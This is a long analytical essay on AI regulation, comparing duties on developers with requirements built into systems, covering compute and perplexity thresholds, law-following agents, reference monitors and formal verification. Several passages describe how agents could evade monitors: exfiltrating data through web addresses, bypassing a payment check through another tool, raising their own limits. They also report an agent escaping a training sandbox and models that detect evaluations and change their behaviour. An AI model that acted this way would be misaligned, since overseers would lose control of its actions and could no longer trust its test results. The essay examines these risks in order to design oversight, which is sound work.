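Ball and Ramakrishnan's best argument for duties on the organisation concerns disclosure. If a law requires developers to report the risks of every new model, someone has to decide when a model counts as new. That is hard because developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. A definition that covered every small adjustment would require constant reports, while a looser one would let important changes go unreported. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the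 developer report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and report major decisions in between, so no one would have to decide when a model counts as new. This approach would also avoid the EU's similar problem with "substantial modification", at least for reporting.

### The 10²⁶ threshold

A threshold for training computation is based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. That number is a *proxy* for how dangerous the model is, meaning a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of one regulators can't measure directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to proxies in general, but they think this one is poor and getting worse.

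In September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It did better than earlier models in mathematics and programming, partly because OpenAI relied heavily on *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards good outputs. It also did better when it had more time to think, which uses computation that a count of training operations leaves out. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

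Counting the operations is also complicated. Legislators would have to decide whether repeated operations count twice when a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved point. They would also have to decide whether the total includes generating artificial training data with another model, and whether the law covers models that use a more efficient design that a covered AI helped to invent. They could settle all these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

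Anthropic's more recent models are a good test of the argument. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Some of them advanced the frontier. The total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, so a broader definition of training would not put them above the threshold. Another contributor to the thread, Vladimir Nesov, cautions that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

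Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute would, on its own, miss capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large AI developers.

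Ball and Ramakrishnan were therefore right that the threshold would miss powerful models. Lowering it tenfold helps for a while, but legislators will have to lower it again if developers continue to get more capability from each operation. Each reduction also brings in more models that are not at the frontier. Anthropic limits its proposal to large developers, so the trigger depends partly on the company. California's SB 53 also combines the 10²⁶ figure with a test of the developer's revenue.

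The disclosure also showed that these totals are hard to verify. Developers usually keep them secret, and outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's. A regulator that relied on public estimates would have applied the law to the wrong models. Research spending is probably easier to check, since accountants already examine a company's books.

Spending is still a proxy, and a developer could stay below $1 billion by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that splitting one up for this purpose would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers, and admit that they have no very good solution for systems behind the frontier. Cheaper training makes that objection more serious,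 because the same progress that brings a model below 10²⁶ operations could eventually bring a dangerous developer's spending below $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that applying the law to any model that shows a dangerous property, instead of relying on proxies, would give developers a reason not to look for such properties. Society depends on developers to find them, and researchers still disagree about how to measure some of them, such as a tendency to deceive. This is a serious objection to using danger as a trigger. It has much less force against a requirement that an agent stop on command, because the developer can't avoid the requirement by remaining ignorant, and an inspector can test compliance independently.

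### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different measurement. Developers first *pretrain* a language model by having it predict a very large body of text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Perplexity* measures how well it does this. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

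$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

$L$ is called the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better prediction. Pachocki regards predictive ability as the main source of a model's intelligence, which later methods mostly draw on.

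In the proposal Kaplan describes, AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The limit applies to the model, but the condition for crossing it is partly organisational.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in response. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it does not reflect anything that happens after that stage. The Japanese site oaoage reproduces some of the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), including scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic calculates.

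| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among developers not to let the loss fall below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable.

The same gap appears over longer periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining then began to improve again, so perplexity is more informative about 2026 than about 2024.

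Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the size of the problem for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, though Ivanov is far from sure that it does. A cap would also push companies to work harder on everything it left out, so it could slow progress by less than this.

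Kaplan also objects that if an agreement capped only pretraining, companies would expand reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). The remaining objection is that a company can shift its score by changing the mix of training or the format of the test.

An outsider would struggle to notice, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Kaplan's post therefore lets outsiders compare how fast two companies' scores are falling, but not the scores themselves. OpenAI has not filled this gap. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in a post on 30 November, but did not say where the first limit should lie, who would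 check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

These objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which would use it alongside other measurements. A rule that halved the pace of AI progress would still have a very large effect.

They also do little to weaken the case for system requirements in general. Computation and perplexity are both proxies, so a developer can meet a limit on either while the danger grows. A requirement that an agent obey a stop command can be tested directly, by checking whether the agent stops. But the properties that most worry regulators of the most advanced models, such as a willingness to deceive, have no test that direct, so regulators must rely on proxies or on supervising the developer.

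### Risks inside the developer

Finally, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some dangers don't come from any product. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures. A law that regulated only the properties of models would not address any of these dangers.

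Internal use creates further risks. A company could, for example, use its best model to trade on the financial markets without selling the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that has both a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model trained on such knowledge. Each might pass a safety test on its own, but the agent could become dangerous if it had access to the weaker model.

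A rule that takes effect when a company puts a product on sale would not apply to a model while it stays inside the company. Kaplan's figures include three Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public one, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Part of this is a problem of timing, which legislators can solve without giving up system requirements. They could require internal agents, too, to keep logs and obey stop commands. SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability before training began. Constantin reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain it during training. A requirement that sandboxes be secure would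 have applied directly to that failure, long before any customer used the model. But only the organisation could decide to pause and lose ground to competitors.

Engineers can make a model harder to steal, for instance by limiting how much data can leave the computers that store it. But they can't build background checks on new employees into a model, and regulators can't learn from an agent's log that its developer has dissolved a safety committee. System requirements therefore could not replace every organisational duty. Outsiders struggle to gather evidence on how well companies carry out these duties. An inspector can buy a product and try to break it, but she needs the company's permission, or a legal power, to find out how it vets its staff.

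## The case for requirements on the system

Supporters of system requirements cite ease of inspection. They also argue that software can prevent a harmful act, and that a check outside the developer's control is more credible than one the developer runs on itself.

### Rules built into technology

The idea that rules can be built into technology is older than AI agents. In *Lex Informatica*, the legal scholar Reidenberg (1997) argued that rules on computer networks come from system designers as well as from law. Designers impose rules through what their systems make possible and what they set as the default. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to recognise and encourage these technical rules.

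*The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) describes four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which means the physical world or, online, the software and hardware. Law and norms threaten a penalty after the act, while architecture can make the act impossible. Lessig observes that American criminal law has special offences for stealing cars and planes but none for stealing skyscrapers, because nobody can carry one away.

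Governments can use architecture deliberately. Lessig imagined a law that required web browsers to offer a "kids mode" and adult sites to block any browser using it. The FBI could then run a program that visited sites in that mode and reported any that failed to block it. Like the inspector who requests a refund of 201 euros, the program would test the product from outside, without any review of the organisation's policies.

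The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, adopted a version of the idea. Article 25 requires data protection "by design and by default". An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must build safeguards into the processing, such as replacing names with codes. By default, it must process only the personal data needed for each purpose.

Data protection by design, required by Article 25 of the GDPR, is a weaker requirement on systems than its name suggests. Article 25 accepts organisational measures alongside technical ones and lets the organisation take cost into account. It also binds the organisation that uses the data, not the firm that makes the software, so a hospital may have to answer for safeguards that its supplier never built. Engin and colleagues, who want public bodies to demand "governability by design", argue that the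 difficulty arises when an agency buys a system. An agency that cannot specify what it needs, or check a supplier's claims, has lost much of its control before the system is in use.

### Speed and coverage

Suppose the online shop's agent makes 50,000 refunds a week, or about one every 12 seconds. Fifty are wrong, and ten of those exceed the 200-euro limit. Under the procedure rule, a reviewer checks 1% of payments at random, which is 500 a week. Each wrong payment has a one in 100 chance of landing in her sample, so on average she finds half an error a week. Her chance of finding any at all is

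$$1-(1-0.01)^{50} \approx 0.395,$$

or just over 39%. In most weeks she finds nothing wrong, although the agent is making as many mistakes as ever.

A larger sample helps, but checking it soon takes a lot of time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, she would need to check nearly 6% of payments, or about 2,900 a week, which would take 97 hours at two minutes each. Checking every payment would occupy more than 40 full-time staff, and unless they checked each payment before the agent made it, the money would already have gone.

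An enforced limit stops all ten oversized payments before any money leaves. It lets through the other 40 wrong payments, such as a refund for a lamp that never broke. The limit is therefore far better than sampling at preventing oversized payments, but it doesn't prevent the other four-fifths of the errors. It does cap their cost at 8,000 euros a week, since each of the 40 payments can be at most 200 euros, provided the software also stops the agent from splitting a 600-euro refund into three.

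Catching the remaining errors takes somebody who can judge a claim. Over ten weeks, reviewing the 1% sample would find about five wrong payments. If three of them involved broken lamps, the shop might start asking for photographs. Review is slow and misses nearly all wrong payments, but it can reveal a kind of mistake nobody thought to write a limit for.

The comparison slightly understates what procedures can do, because a sensible shop wouldn't sample at random. It could tell staff to check every refund above 200 euros before the agent pays it, and they could then catch all ten. The software also guarantees that nobody skips this check on a busy day, though careless approvals would defeat either arrangement.

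In the trade-magazine essay *Why AI Governance Must Move From Policy to Action Architecture*, Otani argues that neither a policy on what an agent should do nor an audit trail of what it did can stop the agent while it is acting. Otani would instead set controls for each type of action. An insurer's agent might summarise evidence, recommend a settlement and release the payment, and the last step needs a much stronger check than the first. Before the agent releases the payment, the software should decide predictably whether to allow it, refuse it or pass it to a person, even if the model itself is unpredictable.

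Engin and colleagues apply a similar argument to government. They write that a parliament that examines an agency's algorithms once a session is reviewing a historical record. They want oversight to run continuously, with software picking out the cases that need human judgement. This would improve on the random sample, but it would still depend on people who have the time and authority to overrule the software.

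### Who judges the system

A limit on an AI system protects the public only if the developer can't quietly raise it. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) finds that no major approach to AI governance meets this condition, because each depends on the developer's cooperation.

Sawaf defines governing as exercising authority over someone or something else, as a referee does. If a football team officiated at its own match, the match would have no referee, rather than a poor one. Sawaf thinks AI developers are in the team's position. Under the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, the company sets the danger thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether to go ahead. Sawaf thinks laws have the same problem, because they reach the system only through what the developer reports.

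However, a company's internal checks might prevent a great deal of harm even if they don't count as governance. Sawaf's argument about shared failures is better than the argument from definition. If one model both grants refunds and judges them, whatever misleads it in one role will probably mislead it in the other. Suppose the agent accepts one fraudulent claim in ten, and a separate checker misses one bad refund in ten. If their failures are independent, one fraudulent claim in 100 succeeds. If the checker is a copy of the agent and accepts the same false claims, the figure stays close to one in ten.

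This is a good reason to put the check in separate software, but that does not require a separate organisation. The shop already owns both the agent and the separate payment code. An outside organisation becomes necessary when the shop itself might raise the limit or bypass it.

Sawaf assesses existing frameworks with a "cross-spectrum test", which arranges threats along a line. Harms to a single user, such as a false answer that she believes, are at one end, and serious actions that AI systems take without human approval are at the other. Deliberate misuse, such as a disinformation campaign, lies near the middle. A framework passes only if it is adequate at every point. Developers' safety training, the EU AI Act and a proposal to let firms choose from a menu of regulatory burdens all fail the test.

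Sawaf's alternative is a judgement layer between the AI system and its users, which neither the developer nor the operator controls. The layer receives each request before the model does and each response or action before it takes effect, and it applies rules that governments write. Outsiders can inspect its decisions. For the refund agent, every customer message and every payment would have to go through an outside body's software.

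The test is too strict to help anyone choose between policies. Seat belts would fail a similar test for road safety because they do nothing for pedestrians. Societies usually combine partial measures, and a test that gives no credit for partial coverage can't show which combination is better. Sawaf's own design also seems to fail the test, because its layer does not cover models that people run on their own computers or in isolated environments. It therefore would not cover an agent that escaped its developer and ran elsewhere, which is the kind of threat at the far end of the line.

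The layer would also need the operator's cooperation. Otani warns that a gate can check only what reaches it, so an operator could avoid its checks on a tool by connecting that tool another way. A law could forbid this, but someone would then have to show that no such connection existed, which is a case of the general problem of proving a system's properties to outsiders.

AI is also less exceptional than Sawaf suggests. Sawaf's models from other fields include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges medicines instead of leaving that to their makers, but the FDA already regulates AI too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that more than 1,250 medical devices using AI had FDA authorisation by early 2025. The FDA can order changes to their labels, recall them or withdraw the authorisation, all without placing its own software between the device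 and the doctor. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong, though this is one analyst's judgement.

Sawaf leaves for later the questions of who would run the checking layer and where its authority would come from, but both seem central. If an operator chose and paid its own checker, the checker would have a reason to please it. A regulator could instead charge every operator a levy and assign the checkers itself, but then a body acting for the state could read and block every exchange between the public and an AI system.

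An independent body would not necessarily be competent to run the layer. Sawaf cites international banking supervision as a precedent, but Engin and colleagues recall that under an earlier version of its rules, banks disclosed their risk models to supervisors who lacked the skill to assess them. The body running the layer would also have staff, a budget and faulty software. The public would want it to publish its rules, test its software and submit to audits, which are organisational duties. Transferring these duties to a body with less to gain from a bad decision may be worth a lot, but it creates another organisation to govern.

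Sawaf defends the layer's design on structural grounds and leaves empirical evaluation to other research, so there are no figures for its errors, delays or cost. Even a small error rate would matter at this volume. If the layer wrongly blocked one in every 1,000 correct refunds, it would turn away about 50 honest customers a week, which is the same as the number of wrong payments.

### Agents that obey the law

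The payment limit and the judgement layer both restrict what the agent can do without changing the agent itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for changing the agent, so that in high-stakes settings, above all in government, the law would require AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. Ramakrishnan also wrote the case for entity-based regulation with Ball, so a person can support both ideas.

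The danger described in the article is an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever this serves the user's interests. Human officials have reasons to refuse illegal orders, including conscience and fear of prison. In one of the article's examples, a prison warden forges a note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. Under American law, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner could not sue the agent, because the statute applies only to a "person". The state itself might be immune from suit.

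O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents *legal actors*, which have duties but not necessarily rights. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Many laws depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. Courts could infer intent from the agent's instructions and recorded reasoning, or legislators could write versions of those laws that do not require intent.

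The proposal focuses mainly on central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and would let an agent take some legal risks rather than require it to obey every law perfectly. People would still bear the legal burden. For instance, an agency might have to show that an agent had reached a minimum score on a test of law-following before using it in a sensitive job.

Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. A law-following agent would instead read the law and apply it to the case, so it would cover much more than a fixed limit.

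| Situation | Limit in the payment software | Law-following agent |
|---|---|---|
| A customer talks the agent into an unapproved 500-euro refund | Blocks the payment | May pay, since generosity is usually legal |
| A customer lies about a broken lamp and asks for 180 euros | Lets the payment through | Probably pays, unless the lie is obvious |
| A manager orders the agent to deny customers refunds that the law guarantees | Has no effect | Should refuse the order |

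Whether an AI system follows the law depends on its trained behaviour, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods offer no strong guarantee that it will. Lack of legal knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 earned several A+ grades.

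But a model can describe the law correctly and still break it. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that research on alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend, undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting compliance. Test scores may not show whether a model will comply, because recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, as Rost points out.

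Others doubt that human law is the right template. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents are fundamentally software. It proposes using the law on human agents as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than applying it to AI directly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when a person does them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. For example, large numbers of agents could learn to get around rules against market manipulation because legislators wrote those rules for human traders.

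Some participants at the workshop worried that duties on agents would deflect attention from developers. *Law-Following AI* answers that developers and users should also have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. This is a good answer, but it makes the agent's separate legal status less important, because a legislator could require lawful behaviour, test for it and fine the company without calling the agent a legal actor.

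### Bad rules, exceptions and appeals

A reliably enforced bad rule can do far more damage than a mistyped refund limit. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that law-following agents could become tools of repression in an autocracy. They observe that an aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse to help. Law-following agents would refuse an illegal order, but they might carry out the same order if the dictator had first changed the law to allow it.

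Written procedures can be just as bad as software rules, although the people who apply them can hold back. A supporter of system requirements could reply that this freedom also lets people ignore good rules, and that engineers can correct a software rule everywhere at once. This reply is persuasive if the software belongs to a shop that wants to fix its mistake, but not very persuasive if it belongs to a government that doesn't.

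A sensible rule can become too harsh if it is always enforced. According to the workshop proceedings, people often resent perfect enforcement of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Legislators may also have written rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively. This is one reason to let a law-following agent take some legal risks, but someone then has to decide how many.

Rules in code are also hard to contest, as Lessig argued using copyright. The law lets people quote or parody a work without its owner's permission, and if the owner sues, they can raise this as a defence. Lessig described "trusted systems", software that could control how often someone read a digital book and whether they could copy from it. Such software could block a quotation that the law allows, and since the owner would never need to sue, the reader would have no court case in which to defend the quotation.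 Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract on grounds of public policy, whereas software carries out its terms automatically. Grimmelmann (2005) summarises Lessig's wider point, which is that technical decisions will have the force of law while defying many assumptions about law.

People may not learn enough about a system to object to it. Some American courts use COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend and whose method is a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but allowed the tool's use with written warnings. Rost thinks ordinary law could solve much of this by forcing disclosure and giving defendants a structured way to challenge the result, because anyone with statistical training could understand how the tool reaches its estimates. COMPAS only informs a judge's decision. If software imposed a decision directly, a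 defendant would have even less chance to object before it took effect.

Engineers can build exceptions and appeals into a system. The refund limit already allows an exception when a manager approves a larger sum. The software could also show the customer which rule blocked her payment and send the dispute to someone with the power to reverse the decision. Lessig himself proposed that the law require such leeway where owners had no incentive to allow it.

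These remedies depend on someone being available to hear the appeal. A customer who waits until Monday for 350 euros suffers little, but a tenant whose housing benefit stops on Friday may lose her home. In cases like the tenant's, a regulator could require the system to keep paying until a person has decided. The regulator would then also need to require the organisation to provide that person.

### The burden on small firms

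Fixed requirements might entrench large companies. If testing and certification cost 100,000 euros a year, a shop that makes 50,000 refunds a week would pay about 4 cents per refund, while a shop that makes 500 would pay nearly 4 euros. A regulator that prescribed one design could also lock in the technology of the companies already selling it. O'Keefe and colleagues, who share some of this concern, warn that making private developers win approval for every agent could seriously hinder innovation if the scheme were badly designed. They suggest disclosure rules as a milder option.

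Organisational duties have fixed costs too, because a small shop must pay someone to write its risk plan. The cost of meeting system requirements may even be easier to share, since a supplier could certify one payment module and sell it to thousands of shops, whereas each shop's oversight procedure has to fit its own staff. A performance standard would also let a newcomer use a cheaper design that meets the limit. Which kind of rule costs small firms more probably depends on how regulators write it.

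### How much harm a limit could prevent

The case for system requirements depends heavily on what share of harm comes from acts that software can recognise, which is an empirical question. The refund example assumed that software could recognise ten of the 50 errors. If the number were 45, an enforced limit would be the obvious priority, and if it were one, the shop should spend its money on better reviewers. Supporters must also show that a limit still holds when a capable agent tries hard to get around it, and that an outsider would notice if the owner switched it off.

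## What can be proved about an AI system

If an inspector requests a refund of 201 euros and the payment software refuses it, she learns what happens to that one request. She could try 10,000 more and still miss one that gets through. A mathematical proof can cover every possible request, including those nobody has thought of, so it can be much stronger evidence that a limit will hold against an agent that tries to get around it. But the proof covers every request only within a mathematical model of the system, and the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) warns that the guarantee is only as good as that model.

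### The parts of a proof

A proof about a system needs a *specification*, which states precisely what should be true, and a *description* of how the system works, in enough detail to reason about. It also needs a *derivation*, which is a series of logical steps from the description to the specification.

Suppose the shop applies its 200-euro limit to the total for each order, so that the agent can't split a large refund into several small ones. Let $T$ be the total the agent has refunded on an order without a manager's approval. The specification is that $T$ never exceeds 200. The description is a single rule: when the agent requests a refund of $a$ euros, the software pays it and adds $a$ to $T$ only if $T + a \le 200$.

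The limit holds at the start because $T$ is zero. Suppose it holds before some request. If the software refuses the request, $T$ stays the same. If it pays, the total becomes $T + a$, which the software has just confirmed is at most 200. The limit therefore holds after that request and, by the same reasoning, after every later one.

The logic is sound, but the shop could still lose money. If the agent requests a refund of −500 euros, the software lowers $T$ to −500, but the bank ignores the negative payment. The agent can then obtain a refund of 700 euros, because −500 + 700 is exactly 200. The proof relies on the assumptions that a negative refund brings money back and that the software handles one request at a time. If two requests for 200 euros arrive together, the software might check both against a total of zero, and the shop would pay 400.

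Both faults are easy to repair once somebody notices them. The software can reject negative amounts and lock an order while it handles a request. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the real system among the main things to check when a developer offers a proof as evidence of safety. An inspector should probably spend most of her time checking that match, since a computer can check the derivation.

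### Rice's theorem

No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever exceed a refund limit of 200 euros. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Any program P that has no access to money can be built into a new program that runs P and, once P finishes, refunds 201 euros. The new program exceeds the limit exactly when P finishes, so a checker that could always detect overpayment would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

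Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property that concerns what programs do, rather than how their code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

*The Two Boundaries*, by Alan McCann of the company Mashin, uses the theorem to argue that a common approach to governing AI must leave gaps. The argument concerns actions, such as payments and emails, and leaves aside the quality of what a model writes. It goes as follows:

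1. Every system has one boundary around the actions it can perform and another around the actions its rules cover.
2. Different people usually set the two boundaries, so they rarely match. Suppose a filter checks an agent's emails for sensitive data, but the agent also has a web browser. It can put the data into a web address and send them out that way. Meanwhile, the filter may be searching for credit card numbers that the agent has no way of obtaining.
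3. The operator could try to close the gap by predicting whether the agent's programs will comply with the rules. But compliance depends on what a program does, so by Rice's theorem no method of prediction is right about every program.
4. The operator should therefore judge something simpler. Programs should be able only to compute and to issue structured requests, and a single checkpoint should decide whether to carry each request out. It can read "refund, order 1234, 180 euros" without knowing anything about the program that produced it.
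5. If no action can happen any other way, the two boundaries coincide.

McCann notes that operating systems and databases already use this separation. Its application to AI is new, as are the 454 computer-checked theorems about the design. The refund agent already has most of the structure, because its payments go through the shop's software. An agent that can run any code on an internet-connected computer lacks this structure, and McCann thinks nobody can add it afterwards as an extra layer.

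### What the theorem leaves open

The design is good, but Rice's theorem supports it less than the argument implies. The theorem rules out a method for checking every program, but a particular program can still be proved correct, as in the proof about the 200-euro limit. An engineer can write a program with such a proof in mind.

A checker can also reject any program it cannot verify. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but allows one that never approves a bad program and sometimes rejects a good one, which is often enough for a regulator. The law could require developers to supply a proof with the program, and to rewrite the program if they cannot find a proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking a finished one is routine for a computer.

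A monitor can compare the amount of a payment with 200 when the agent requests it, so it doesn't have to predict anything. McCann's checkpoint does this, so the theorem can't be an objection to checking actions as they arrive. The weakness of ordinary monitoring is that some actions may never reach the monitor.

McCann illustrates that weakness with a calculation. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the probability that at least one of 100 independent actions escapes it is

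$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

After 1,000 actions the figure is above 99.99%. The calculation assumes that the agent picks a route at random for each action. This is unrealistic, and the figure could be too high or too low. An agent that uses the same three monitored tools all day may never leave the covered area, while one that is looking for a way out could find the gap long before its hundredth action.

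Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a single reply from a language model either, because a model of fixed size reading a message of limited length can receive only finitely many inputs. Trying them all is possible in principle but not in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ messages of 1,000 tokens. The theorem matters most for agents that write and run their own programs, because nobody knows in advance what those programs will be.

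In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for monitoring and updating AI systems continuously. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system can handle only a limited amount of information, so some instances will exceed its limit however fast the computer is. These impossibility results are a good reason not to expect one certificate to settle every question about an AI system forever, but an engineer can still choose a payment checkpoint simple enough to verify.

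### What a monitor can enforce

Security engineers call this kind of checkpoint a *reference monitor*, a component that allows or refuses each action a program attempts. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson set out three conditions: the program must be unable to act without invoking the monitor, the monitor must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to verify.

The refund agent could fail any of these conditions. If it can also issue gift vouchers through a different tool, it can give away 500 euros without invoking the payment check. If it has permission to edit the shop's settings, it can raise its own limit. If the shop uses a second language model to approve payments, the monitor is far too large and complicated to verify, though it may still catch bad refunds that a simple rule would miss.

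The first condition is hard to meet because somebody has to list every route by which an agent can affect the world. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, list eight kinds, including the network, shared files, money, and starting new copies of an agent, and state that leaving one out invalidates any claim to cover them all. They also require that the decision, its record and the action form one indivisible step, which would prevent the two simultaneous refunds.

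Romanchuk and Bondar's main addition is to treat an increase in authority as itself an action. When an engineer connects the voucher tool, no money moves, so a monitor that checks only payments would miss it. They would require the monitor to approve and record the new connection, as well as any relaxation of the rules, such as raising the limit to 500 euros. Their definition deliberately includes some harmless changes, so a shop that reorganised its software every week would create many reviews, and staff might start approving them without looking.

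Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only some policies. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered a monitor that sees a program's actions one at a time and can stop the program before a forbidden action. Any policy it can enforce must allow each run of the program to be judged separately. A violation must also occur at some definite point, after which nothing could put it right. If $P$ is the set of runs that comply with the policy, and $\sigma$ is a run that doesn't, then

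$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } n,\ \sigma_{1 \ldots n}\,\tau \notin P \text{ for every continuation } \tau,$$

where $\sigma_{1 \ldots n}$ stands for the first $n$ actions of the run. Computer scientists call this a *safety property*, in a narrower sense of "safety" than the everyday one.

The rule "Never pay over 200 euros without approval" meets the condition because a violation would happen at the moment of payment, when the monitor can check the amount and the approval. "Every valid claim gets paid eventually" doesn't meet it, because the agent could still pay later, however long the customer has waited. A 14-day deadline would set a definite time at which the rule is broken, but stopping the agent on the fourteenth day wouldn't pay the customer. The monitor would have to be able to make the payment itself or call a member of staff.

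An auditor can't check a ban on treating customers differently because of their postcode by looking at one customer's refund, because it doesn't show whether the agent would have paid her if she had lived elsewhere. The auditor has to compare runs, for instance by sending the agent pairs of claims that differ only in the address.

Each violation of "Pay only customers who are entitled" happens at a definite time, as with the payment limit, but the monitor can't tell when one occurs because it can't observe whether a lamp really broke. If an honest and a dishonest customer send identical messages, the monitor must make the same decision for both, however clever its program is.

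The shop can change this by giving the monitor data on whether the customer is entitled to payment. Suppose customers must return the lamp, and a warehouse clerk inspects it and signs a record if it is broken. The monitor can then enforce the rule "pay only if there is a signed record for this order". Engineers could prove that the software follows this rule, but whether the record is true depends on the clerk. The shop would need to train the clerk and check their work, so part of the system requirement has become an organisational duty.

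*Containment Verification* (2026), which proposes proving limits on agents without relying on how their models behave, makes a similar distinction. Its method covers properties that engineers can state in terms of an agent's actions, their details and the state of the system. It excludes truthfulness, deception and manipulation, which depend on what the agent's words mean. According to the paper, the guarantee applies to a mathematical version of the software, not the Python program that actually runs, and a specification can pass every check while requiring nothing. For example, software that never marks a payment "large" satisfies a rule that every payment marked "large" needs approval.

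### Proofs about the model itself

Properties such as truthfulness depend on the model, so proofs about the trained network would be useful. Engineers can produce such proofs for small networks and narrow properties, typically whether a small change in the input can alter the answer.

One method tracks the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. If a lender's network approves any application when this output exceeds 1, it will approve every application whose inputs fall within those ranges, and nobody needs to test them one by one.

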